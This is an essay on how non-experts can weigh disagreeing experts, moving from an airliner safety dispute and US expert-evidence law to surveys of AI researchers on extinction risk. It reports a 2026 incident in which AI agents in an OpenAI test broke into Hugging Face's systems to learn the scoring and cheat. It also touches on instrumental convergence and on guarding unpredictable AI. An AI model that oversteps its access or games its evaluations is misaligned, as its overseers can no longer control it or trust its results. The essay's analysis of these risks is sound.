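Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, agrees that siding with the majority of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that people who merely follow an expert can still add evidence. He thinks Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a survey of the debate in Portuguese, illustrate the objection with a weather forecaster. Suppose several sensible people believe his forecast only because he made it. They may be bad at forecasting but good at judging forecasters, perhaps because they know how often he has been right. Their trust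 in him is then a reason to take his forecast more seriously.

The same numbers show how this could work for the airliner. Suppose the manager doesn't know whether the engineer is careful or careless, and thinks the two equally likely. A careful engineer would approve 95% of safe aircraft and 5% of unsafe ones, while a careless one would approve 95% of both. On average, the engineer would approve 95% of safe aircraft and 50% of unsafe ones, which is the same ratio as before, 1.9. Then a colleague who has never looked at the aircraft backs the engineer's verdict. She backs careful engineers 90% of the time and careless ones 30% of the time, whether or not the aircraft is safe. Her support raises the ratio from 1.9 to about 3.5, and the probability that the aircraft is safe from 88% to 93%.

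This is consistent with Goldman's formula. To the manager, the colleague is more likely to agree when the aircraft is safe, because an engineer who approves an unsafe aircraft is probably careless, and she tends not to back careless engineers. If the manager already knew whether the engineer was careless, the colleague's support would add no evidence that the aircraft is safe. Coady's objection therefore matters most to the people Goldman wanted to help, those who know least about the experts.

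Alexandra (2014), in a review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, applies the idea to climate change. Even if most climate scientists relied on a few colleagues for their belief that humans are warming the planet, they would be good judges of which colleagues to trust. Alexandra finds this argument persuasive and takes it as a reason for laypeople to accept the majority view.

Coady gives a qualified defence of numbers, drawing on economists' work on *information cascades*. In a cascade, people copy earlier choices without using what they know themselves. A hundred people can then agree based on the first two or three opinions. So the manager should ask the ten colleagues what they know about the engineer as well as the duct. If they have only read the company's press release, their opinions add almost no evidence.

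### Credentials and interests

Goldman treats a degree or professional licence as another form of agreement, since the people who award it are satisfied that the holder has mastered the field's methods and basic facts. The professor's professorship is good evidence that she understands how electronics overheat. If the aviation regulator has made the engineer a designee, it has assessed him personally, but neither his appointment nor hers involved an assessment of this duct.

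The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson ranks experts by their qualifications, from people with a first degree up to active researchers and winners of major grants and awards. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replies that long-running disputes have experts with excellent credentials on both sides. Frederick Seitz, for example, who supported campaigns against climate science, had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences. In the airliner case, the ranking would probably also put the professor above the engineer, although the engineer may know far more about this aircraft.

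An expert's interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of that gap could have an innocent explanation, such as companies mainly funding studies of their most promising drugs, but it is large enough to give readers reason to check who funded a study.

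The engineer's salary makes his reassurance weaker evidence. If he would lose his job for calling the aircraft unsafe, he might call it safe whether or not it was, and the likelihood ratio of his reassurance would be close to 1. For the same reason, a warning from him would be very strong evidence. The manager shouldn't ignore him altogether, because people close to a piece of work can be both biased and better informed, as Li found with grant reviewers.

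The professor may have interests too. She may consult for a rival manufacturer or enjoy being on television. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because the other experts a novice might consult would also have it. For example, researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for money may all exaggerate how strong their evidence is.

### Why track records are hard to use

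Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Hardly anyone can predict today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular date in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't. A novice can similarly judge a mechanic by whether the car runs after the repair.

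Levy points out that this works better for repairs than for maintenance. New brake pads that work well show that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Most of an aircraft's safety precautions are like maintenance. If the manufacturer adds a second cooling duct and the computers never overheat, the professor can say her advice worked, and the engineer can say the duct was a waste of money.

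Catastrophic failures are also too rare to show which experts judge aircraft safety well. If a serious flaw has a 30% chance of causing a crash in the first ten years, a critic who correctly called the aircraft unsafe would still have a 70% chance of looking wrong at the end of that period.

Even complete and accurate track records can mislead people. Huang's *Track Records* describes a computer model of scientists trying to find out how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and updates their beliefs on the result, some more accurately than others. Everyone can see how well everyone else has predicted the tosses so far. In one version, the scientists learn only from their own tosses, while in the other they also shift towards the average opinion of the colleagues with the best records.

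Over 600 runs of the model, the scientists who listened to the best predictors had less accurate beliefs on average than those who listened to nobody. It also became much harder to tell which scientists were accurate by looking at whom the others trusted. In the early rounds, some scientists had good records by luck, and their opinions spread to everyone else.

Longer records did not fix this, because by then the scientists' views were so similar. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time, and one scientist estimates 70% while another estimates 72%. With Huang's scoring method, the first scientist would need about 8,400 tosses to have a 98% chance of having the better record.

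Huang then had the scientists wait until the 51st round to listen to anyone, which made them much more accurate. Having half of them choose at random whom to listen to helped less. Huang notes that Bruner and Holman got more optimistic results from a similar model, in which scientists learned slowly whom to trust, and warns against applying such simple models directly to real science. But early luck seems likely to be a worse problem in aviation, where nobody can wait for 50 crashes before deciding whom to believe. If the professor is famous for predicting one accident, the manager can't easily tell whether she was skilful or lucky.

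Both experts would have a longer track record if they wrote down predictions about ordinary tests, as the manufacturer could ask its own reviewers to do. The manager could compare the predictions with the results without knowing any electronics, though somebody would still have to make sure that the tests were honest and relevant.

### Is the professor trespassing?

The manufacturer might say that the professor should keep to electronics. Ballantyne, who coined the term "epistemic trespassing", argued in a 2019 article that experts who pass judgement in another field usually lack some of its evidence or the skill to interpret it. They may not notice, because seeing what one is missing often takes knowledge of the field. He concluded that experts who realise they are trespassing should usually be much less confident. He allowed exceptions, such as when an expert's skills carry over to the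 new field.

The professor is speaking within her field when she says that electronics fail if they get too hot. To conclude that the aircraft is unsafe, she also needs to know how likely the duct is to become blocked, how air moves around the computers and what the crew would do after a warning. Those are questions for a maintenance engineer, an airflow specialist and a psychologist.

But the manufacturer's engineer has not mastered all those fields either. If he designed the computers, he is outside his specialism when he predicts how pilots will react to a warning. Many questions need evidence and methods from several fields, and Ballantyne called these "hybridized". Whether an airliner is safe is one of them, so anyone who answers it alone is probably trespassing on a field outside their own.

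It can even be hard to say where a field ends. Johnny Brennan, another philosopher, treats the physicist William Happer as a trespasser for denying that humans are changing the climate. Levy replies that climate science uses a lot of physics, so Happer's background in physics doesn't settle whether he is trespassing.

By Levy's definition, an expert trespasses only if he settles a question outside his competence by assessing the evidence himself. The engineer does not trespass if he says that the cooling team tested the duct and that he is relying on its report, and the professor does not trespass by asking whether anyone ran the test. The manager can apply this definition by asking each of them which parts of their conclusion they worked out themselves and who worked out the rest.

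### Can novices do this at all?

Levy thinks that Goldman's five kinds of evidence are the right ones, but that novices can't use them to settle the disputes in which they most need help. For instance, novices can't tell whether experts agree too readily unless they know how much those experts should rely on each other. Biologists rightly take much of evolutionary theory on trust, and most scientific papers have several authors who can't repeat each other's work. An outsider can't easily tell this healthy dependence from groupthink. Levy finds a similar difficulty with each of the other kinds of evidence. He argues that if experts are unreliable when they judge disputes in other fields, novices must be at least as unreliable.

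Levy thinks that people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will be impressed by the professor's chair, and someone who trusts the aviation regulator will be impressed by the aircraft's certificate. Both use credentials sensibly but reach opposite conclusions. In his view, checking credentials more carefully won't help people who already trust the wrong institutions.

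Watson (2025) also argues, in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, that the public is not equipped to decide between experts. He was replying to Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik, who had argued that people have an expert's authority only if the public regards them as experts.

Levy's argument is strongest for disputes like the one over climate change, where well-funded groups have spent decades making bad evidence look good. He says that if a criterion could settle a lasting dispute, people would probably have used it already. But the dispute about the cooling duct may be only a week old, and perhaps nobody has asked whether the engineer tested the duct. Levy accepts that the criteria filter out some unreliable testimony, so they may look worse than they are if we count only the disputes they failed to end.

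Levy also compares novices with experts, but the manager's only alternative may be to guess. A criterion that picked the right expert 60% of the time would be a poor substitute for expertise but better than a coin toss. Levy could reply that the manager can't know whether the figure is 60% or 45%. That is a serious problem, especially if one side has hired people to look trustworthy. It is less serious when the criterion is a simple fact that nobody in this dispute denies, such as who pays the engineer.

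Trusted institutions can still be wrong. In early 2018, a person who trusted the FAA would have had good reason to believe the Boeing 737 MAX was safe. Levy doesn't claim that trust is always right, and he wants societies to make the signs of trustworthiness more reliable. He compares this to how trade associations and government rules replaced personal reputation when buyers no longer knew sellers. For the manager, more reliable signs would mean an independent body that could read the manufacturer's file and publish its findings.

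Levy seems right that the manager can't work out whether the duct is dangerous, and often can't be very confident which expert is right. But the manager can make a reasonable decision without settling either question. Booking another aircraft for a few months might cost little, and meanwhile the regulator could say whether it had examined the duct. An airline that had already bought 50 of the aircraft would have a harder choice.

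### Should an expert be an authority or an adviser?

On one view, a layperson should treat an expert as an authority. As Alexandra explains, an authority's opinion replaces whatever other reasons the layperson had for believing or doing something. A patient who takes a medicine only because the doctor said so treats the doctor this way.

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, prefers to think of experts as advisers, who offer evidence and explanations that the layperson weighs with everything else he knows. People who instead set aside all their own reasons whenever an authority speaks have no way to notice when he says something outrageous. They also have no way to choose between two authorities who contradict each other, since they have given up the reasons that might have helped them.

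This suits the airliner dispute, because "safe" is partly a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. *What do experts know*, an essay written early in the Covid-19 pandemic, warns that expert opinions often include values and other things outside the expert's field. If the engineer says only that the aircraft is safe, the manager can't tell whether the engineer means that the computers won't overheat or that they will overheat too rarely to justify a second duct. An adviser would have to explain which the engineer meant.

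An adviser's reasons may still be too technical for the manager to judge, and a charming expert may explain a bad argument better than a shy one explains a good one. But the manager can pass the reasons on to someone who can check them.

### What a judge has to decide

Judges often face a version of the manager's problem. If the aircraft crashed and the victims' families sued, a judge with no training in electronics might have to decide whether the professor's opinion was reliable enough for a jury to consider. The judge would not have to decide whether the professor was right. If the judge allowed her testimony, the jury might hear the engineer as well.

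After *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 case about an early lie detector, American federal courts commonly required the method behind an expert's testimony to have gained general acceptance in its field. Goldman points to this test as a legal precedent for judging one expert by the opinions of others. But the test can keep out a sound new method and let in a poor one that is popular throughout its field.

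The Supreme Court replaced the general acceptance test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two children and their parents claimed that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused the children's birth defects. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies and found none that showed the drug to be harmful. The families had eight experts, who relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a new analysis of the published data. The lower courts had rejected this evidence because its methods were not generally accepted.

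The Supreme Court said that trial judges must check for themselves whether an expert's reasoning is sound and relevant to the case. It suggested asking whether the theory can be tested and has been, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often the method is wrong, and whether the field accepts it. None of these is decisive alone. The Court sent the case back, and the appeals court excluded the families' evidence again.

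Two of these questions rely on other experts' opinions, and the error rate is a kind of track record for a method. So the judge has much the same evidence as Goldman's novice, and much the same difficulty using it. Chief Justice Rehnquist, who disagreed with part of the decision, worried that it might require judges to become "amateur scientists", which Levy might call trespassing.

Judges have some powers that the travel manager lacks. They can order a manufacturer to show its files to the other side's expert and, if necessary, ban their publication. If they don't trust either side's witness, they can appoint their own expert, though they seldom do.

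### An engineer and a worn tyre

*Daubert* was about scientific evidence and left unclear whether the same duty applied to engineers who rely on experience. The Supreme Court answered that question in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999). In July 1993, a tyre on Patrick Carmichael's minivan burst and the vehicle overturned, killing one passenger and injuring others. The family sued the tyre's manufacturer and distributor. Their expert was Dennis Carlson, a mechanical engineer who had worked for the tyre company Michelin for ten years.

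Carlson had not designed the tyre, but he was able to examine it. He believed that its tread had separated from the layers underneath, and that either a defect or misuse must have caused this. By misuse he meant running the tyre with too little air or too much weight. He looked for four physical signs of misuse, such as extra wear on the tyre's shoulders. If he found fewer than two, he concluded that the tyre had been defective.

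The tyre was about five years old, had no tread left in places and had at least two badly repaired punctures. Carlson admitted that it showed all four signs to some degree, but said that none was significant. He had formed his first opinion from photographs and did not inspect the tyre until the morning he first testified. He couldn't say whether it had travelled more than 10,000 miles or more than 50,000.

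The trial judge refused to let him testify that the tyre was defective. An appeals court reversed that decision because it thought *Daubert* did not cover testimony based on experience. The Supreme Court sided with the trial judge. It held that judges must check every kind of expert testimony for reliability, though they need not ask the same questions each time. An expert in court has to work with the "same level of intellectual rigor" that a specialist in the field would use outside court.

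The Court objected to how Carlson got from what he saw to what he concluded, not to his qualifications or to the idea that an engineer can learn something by looking at a tyre. Nothing in the record showed that other tyre experts used his rule of two signs, or that they could distinguish significant wear from insignificant wear as finely as he claimed to. Outsiders in other fields can make the same mistake. The professor can see from a drawing that the two computers share a duct, but she needs a reliable method to conclude from this that they will fail together.

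A court that excludes an opinion has not found it false. The tyre may have been defective, even though Carlson's opinion was not a reliable way for the family to show it.

### The 2023 change to Rule 702

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in American federal courts. Since 2000 it has required an expert to have enough facts, to use reliable methods and to apply them reliably to the case. The committee responsible for the rule found that many judges were not enforcing these requirements. Those judges left it to the jury to weigh doubts about an expert's facts or how he had applied his method.

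An amendment that took effect on 1 December 2023 makes explicit that the side calling an expert must show the judge that its witness more likely than not meets each requirement. It also requires the expert's opinion to reflect a reliable application of the method to the facts. The committee explained that an expert must not claim more than the method can support, but it did not require experts to be certain or free of mistakes.

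If the professor had seen only the published drawings, a judge might let her say that a blocked duct would cut off cooling air to both computers. But the judge should probably stop her from saying that the aircraft was unsafe, because she would have no figures for how hot the computers get or how often ducts become blocked. Likewise, if the engineer had never seen a test of a blocked duct, his years at the company would not be enough to let him tell a jury that the computers would keep working.

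### What engineers should know before they speak

Most arguments about safety never reach a court, and nobody checks a professor's reasoning before she talks to a newspaper. The code of ethics of the US National Society of Professional Engineers makes engineers responsible for some of this checking themselves. It allows them to give technical opinions in public if they base them on "knowledge of the facts and competence in the subject matter". These two requirements are close to what this report has called access and competence.

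The code doesn't specify how many of the facts an engineer must know. It makes more sense to require enough facts to support the particular claim than to require all of them, which would allow only insiders to criticise a design and let a manufacturer silence everyone else by withholding its records. The professor knows enough to say that the drawings show one duct and that she has found no published test of what happens when it is blocked, but not enough to say that the aircraft will crash.

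Engineers must also be truthful and include all relevant information in their reports and statements. If an interested party is paying them to comment on a technical matter, they must first name that party and disclose any interest of their own. The manufacturer's engineer would therefore have to say that he was speaking for the company. If he knew of a test in which the computers had overheated, he could not leave it out of a report that called the cooling system safe.

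The society can enforce its code only against its own members. State licensing boards have similar rules, but most professors and many engineers who work for manufacturers don't need a licence. The travel manager can still ask both experts to do what the code requires. The engineer might then say that he works for the manufacturer, that his team ran both computers for 40 minutes without cooling air, and that he doesn't know how often ducts become blocked. The professor might say that she has seen only the drawings and would withdraw her objection if an independent engineer confirmed the test. They would no longer be contradicting each other, and the manager could ask the regulator whether anyone outside the company had seen the results.

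## Does the aircraft comparison hold for experts on AI risk?

Some people who warn about AI compare it to an airliner whose engineers doubt that it is safe. In a 2023 television interview, the technology critic Aza Raskin asked the presenter Lester Holt to imagine he was about to board an aircraft and half the engineers who built it had said there was a 10% chance it would crash and kill everyone. Holt replied, "Leave me at the gate!", as quoted in *Video Link*, an online forum post about the interview.

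Raskin took his figures from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that asks AI researchers for forecasts. The 738 respondents had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences on machine learning, the field in which engineers produce software by training it on data. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) reported that 48% of them saw at least a 10% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI on humanity would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median answer was 5%, and a quarter answered zero.

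The argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. If 48% of respondents had said 10% and everyone else had said zero, the average would still be 4.8%. An airliner that crashed on 4.8% of its flights would last about 21 flights, or a week on short routes. A passenger should refuse to board whether the estimate is 10% or 1%, provided the people who made it can judge the risk.

Raskin's comparison makes the AI Impacts survey's findings sound more certain than they are. The engineers in his comparison had built the aircraft and were talking about a finished machine. AI Impacts asked published researchers about AI systems that nobody has built yet, and most of those researchers had probably never worked on the largest AI systems.

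### Who answered, and who didn't?

About 17% of the people AI Impacts invited in 2022 took part. The true share of worried researchers could be anywhere from about 8%, if none of the others would have given a figure of 10% or more, to about 91%, if all of them would have. We can therefore conclude very little from the response rate alone, and it matters why people declined.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes two experts who did not take the next survey, in 2023. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took a doomer's point of view. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected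 that busy senior people were less likely to respond than junior ones.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied to such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so most people would not have known that it included questions about extinction. AI Impacts paid respondents, and 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. Her best evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans gave a median answer of 5%, the same as everyone else. The survey therefore did not get that figure by attracting people who were already worried.

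This is a fairly good answer to the charge of bias, but it raises a doubt about expertise. Someone who has discussed a subject only a few times is not much of an authority on it. If an engineer had hardly ever thought about whether a wing might break, his 5% estimate would alarm passengers less. Grace adds that people who had thought about the question a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures. Reflection therefore doesn't seem to remove the concern about AI, though people who think the danger is tiny have less reason to spend time on it.

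### What did the researchers mean by 10%?

"Extremely bad" could cover many outcomes, so in 2022 Grace added two questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first was about future AI advances in general, and the median answer was 5%. The second was only about humans failing to control AI, and the median was 10%. The second risk is part of the first, so it can't be more likely, just as an aircraft can't be more likely to crash from engine failure than to crash at all. Different people answered the two questions, and Grace thinks the gap may be due to chance, because the true median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%.

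The new wording also covers outcomes other than everyone dying, whereas the aircraft in Raskin's version kills everyone on board. Estimates for the two can differ widely. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a companion page to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who put the chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that humanity would somehow have ruined its future by then at 46%. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how much of its respondents' probability is for literal extinction, and that the share may be low.

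Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part in the 2023 survey, complained that its questions never specified how AI would cause extinction. Dietterich objected that, for some questions, respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build a machine better than humans at every task. He also doubts that most respondents do a careful risk analysis, according to Scientific American.

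The answers change with the wording. In 2022, AI Impacts asked some people how many years it would take for such a machine to have a given chance of existing, and asked others how likely one was to exist after a given number of years. The first group's answers implied an even chance in 29 years, and the second group's in 46. Grace also discusses an experiment in which Karger and colleagues showed people examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than usual. An answer of 5% reduced by that much would be about 1 in 20 million. Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that nobody knows whether the lower answers are more accurate.

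She defends the survey mainly because it shows that many people working in AI are worried about extinction, when people used to say that none were. She does not claim that the forecasts are reliable. Rough guesses are enough to show that many are worried, which is a good reason to investigate the danger, but they can't give the passenger the kind of probability that engineers can calculate for a part with a long service record.

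Asking for one number is also a problem because the chance that AI causes a disaster depends partly on what governments and companies do about it, whereas the chance that an aircraft crashes on its next flight hardly depends on what the public thinks of it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out on their page that one person may give a high figure because he thinks the world can't prevent a catastrophe, and another because she thinks it can but won't. Those two people would give a passenger, or a government, very different advice.

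### What has changed since 2022?

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them, according to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the average answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

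"Half of them say 10%" is now true of the more explicit questions as a group. The median has doubled, but that can happen even if few answers change, when most people choose round numbers. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave 10% or more on the "extremely bad" question, and the median was 5%. If another 3% of respondents had moved up to 10%, the median would have been 10%.

The new answers are no more consistent than the old ones. Respondents gave an even chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the even-chance date was 2098. It is hard to see why a machine that can do every task would need another 56 years before it could do every job, and AI Impacts can't fully explain the gap.

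A different survey seems to contradict these results. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses responses that 4,260 researchers gave in June and July 2024. One question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", let them answer in their own words. Only 3% of those who answered it named existential risk. More people named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or the effect on jobs (7%). Worries about keeping AI under control were counted separately, at 4%.

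A person's biggest worry need not be the disaster they think most likely, or even the worst one. If an airline asked its engineers what worried them most about flying, many might say pollution, and the airline would still not know how likely they thought a crash was. Similarly, a researcher can think there is a 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity in 40 years but worry more about fake videos in this year's election.

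Still, the two results seem at odds. If both surveys represent the same population, at least 44% of researchers would give a 10% chance of extinction or something close to it, yet name a different worry first. An engineer who gave an airliner a 10% chance of crashing would surely name the crash as his main concern. Perhaps distant disasters trouble people less than near ones. It is also likely that many of the people who wrote 10% did not hold it as a settled belief.

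O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that AI researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", but that seems too broad a conclusion to draw from a question about one worry. Their sample is also no more representative than Grace's. They report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed responses from about 4% of the people they invited.

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked a small group of 103 people both kinds of question. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that most thought the main risks came from how people use AI and from its effects on society. But about 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that an AI able to improve itself would be a major risk to humanity within five years.

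### What do the builders themselves think?

Raskin's comparison would fit better if the warnings came from people who build the most advanced systems. The 2024 survey probably under-represents them, because the leading companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts recruits respondents.

Some of them have given similar figures. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. The non-profit Palisade Research has published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech account of the series, reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind,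 puts the risk at about one in two. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says it is at least 10%.

Palisade's interviewees have the access that most survey respondents lack, but nobody knows how many of their colleagues agree with them. Palisade found them through personal contacts, and it admits that members of safety teams are over-represented and that people with something to say were more likely to accept. Relying on these interviews would be like judging an airliner by interviewing only the engineers who had asked to speak to a reporter. Their warnings would be a reason to inspect the aircraft, but they wouldn't show what half of the engineers think.

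Their motives are also harder to judge than an aircraft engineer's. Goldman recommends that novices consider experts' interests, among other evidence, and an expert's warning about their own employer's product would normally be strong evidence. But while warning that an airliner could be deadly would not help its manufacturer sell more of them, a similar warning from an AI company might attract investors by suggesting that its product is extraordinarily powerful. Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's statement as either a public-relations blunder or deliberate "fear marketing" before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade that people should be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

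The marketing theory doesn't explain everything. Axios notes that influential researchers have said similar things for years. Jeffrey Ladish, another of Palisade's interviewees, left Anthropic because he thought AI needed real government oversight.

### Nobody chose the parts

Even the builders of an AI model don't know it the way aircraft designers know a wing. An engineer who designs a riveted joint chooses the size and spacing of the rivets and can usually say why. A large AI model is a program containing billions of numbers, which start out more or less random and which nobody chooses individually. Engineers give the model an example, such as a sentence with the next word missing. A computer measures how far the model's guess is from the right word, then adjusts each number slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. After a vast number of adjustments, the model guesses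 well. The engineers chose the examples, the program's layout and the rule for adjusting the numbers, but they can't say what most of the numbers do.

Engineers verify an ordinary system, meaning they show that it does what its designers specified, largely by understanding how it works in every circumstance. Bloomfield and Rushby, who call themselves outsiders to AI, say that this is seldom feasible for behaviour a system has learned. AI models are therefore hard to verify, whereas verification is the part of aircraft engineering that has gone best.

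Experts on AI risk have trouble with the earlier steps too. The designers of an autopilot can describe the aircraft, the weather and the trained crew, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't list all the hazards because it doesn't know whether the model will be used in a school, a hospital or a bank. The FAA avoids this problem by certifying aviation software only as part of a specific function in a particular aircraft.

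Bloomfield and Rushby suggest borrowing another method from older industries, in which engineers put a simple, well-understood guard around a system they can't fully predict. Operators of a nuclear reactor don't need to follow every event in the core if a separate device can shut the reactor down when the temperature or pressure leaves a safe range. A bank might let an AI model make payments but have an ordinary program block any above a fixed sum. This works when engineers can say in advance what the system must never do and can detect it. It helps less when a model finds a harmful action nobody thought to forbid. In companies' and governments' plans for AI safety, Bloomfield and Rushby found mostly weaker methods, such as asking testers to provoke bad behaviour and then adjusting the model.

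### How large is the insider's advantage?

Developers still know a lot that outsiders don't, such as what data they used and what went wrong during training. They also have internal test results, records of how the model behaved in use, and newer, unreleased models. Engineers who have trained many models probably also have tacit knowledge about which changes cause trouble.

An aircraft designer knows why the parts are as they are, but nobody knows much about why an AI model's parts are as they are. More of the AI developer's advantage is therefore access, which a company can share. If the rival company's engineer received the full file on an AI model and a copy to experiment with, she might come closer to the insiders' understanding than she could with an aircraft. Without that access she may be further behind, because she could be studying last year's model while the company works on its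 successor.

One incident in 2026 illustrates both points. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and that its own researchers running the test had not known, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article. OpenAI then invited two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to SMARTmania, they found that about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it.

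The insiders missed something serious in their own test. Outsiders who had trained none of the models could reconstruct much of what had happened once OpenAI let them see the evidence. But like the reviewers of the 737 MAX, these outsiders knew which event to examine.

### Is general competence enough?

If nobody has detailed design knowledge of an AI model, general competence in machine learning should count for more in judging it than general competence in aeronautics does in judging an airliner. Much of what anyone knows about these models comes from training and testing other models, and many published researchers have done that. They know that a model can do well on a test for the wrong reasons and then fail when conditions change. Like the psychologists who were good at designing experiments outside their specialism, they should be able to tell whether a company's tests support its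 conclusions. Most also don't work for the companies. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

Estimating the chance of human extinction also requires judgements about future technology, security, economics and politics, so it is one of the "hybridized" questions on which almost every expert is trespassing. Many machine-learning researchers also don't know the arguments of the people who study this danger. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those invited. All of them knew at least a little about machine-learning algorithms, but 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. This is the prediction that advanced AI systems with quite different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such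 as staying switched on.

Field found two clusters of opinion. One group saw AI as a tool that humans can control and tended to agree that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". The other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own and thought catastrophic risks were important. Safety researchers rated the statement about turning AI off 1.3 on average, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and academics rated it 2.9. The least worried people were also the least familiar with ideas from safety research.

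Not knowing the term "instrumental convergence" is less damning than it would be for most aeronautical engineers never to have learned about common-cause failures, because engineers have seen those failures destroy aircraft, while instrumental convergence began as a theoretical prediction. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety, so worry could lead to familiarity rather than the other way round. Field's sample included at most about ten safety researchers, and most of them came through the Cambridge fellowship Field belonged to. These researchers had gaps too, since they knew less than the other participants about some of the more technical ideas in machine learning.

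Although the two sides disagreed about the size of the danger, 77% of all respondents thought that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

As another reason for caution, O'Donovan and colleagues mention research on earlier technologies, which suggests that the people closest to a technology are often less certain about it than people one step away. If that is true of AI, a typical conference author may be close enough to the leading companies to feel confident about their systems but too far away to see what goes wrong with them.

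### What does the disagreement itself mean?

Individual experts' estimates of AI risk differ far more than aeronautical engineers' estimates of an airliner's safety would. Field contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who thinks it is effectively zero.

In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, another page from their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such disagreement is a sign of an immature field. In most technologies, they say, immaturity is reassuring because people can't build something powerful without understanding it. When physicists still disagreed about the basic properties of matter, they were nowhere near building an atomic bomb. But AI companies can produce powerful systems by training them, without understanding how they work.

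An aeronautical engineer who didn't understand lift would be unlikely to produce a working airliner, so an airliner that flies is some evidence that its designers understand how it works. A capable AI model is weaker evidence that its developers understand it.

But the disagreement also weakens the warnings. If equally qualified people give answers from zero to 99%, most of them must be badly wrong, and a passenger can't assume that the wrong ones are the optimists. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the risk at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Yudkowsky and Soares advise readers to judge the arguments for themselves, but Goldman's novice can't easily do that.

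Track records would help, but experts can't build one for predicting extinction, which can happen only once and would leave nobody to check the forecasts. According to Insider.gr, the Forecasting Research Institute tries to get round this by asking AI experts and experienced forecasters for specific predictions and then measuring their accuracy. This can show who is good at predicting the near future of AI, but not whether the same people are right about a disaster unlike anything in their record.

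Raskin's passenger therefore has good reason to ask for an inspection of the aircraft, but less reason to believe any particular figure. An inspection would also be more useful than another survey, because inspectors could examine actual systems. How much they could learn would depend on what they were allowed to see.

### Four levels of AI audit

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and publicly available products. When a company gives assessors more access, it usually does so under a private contract and can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to check the safety claims of companies whose models are no more than a year behind the best.

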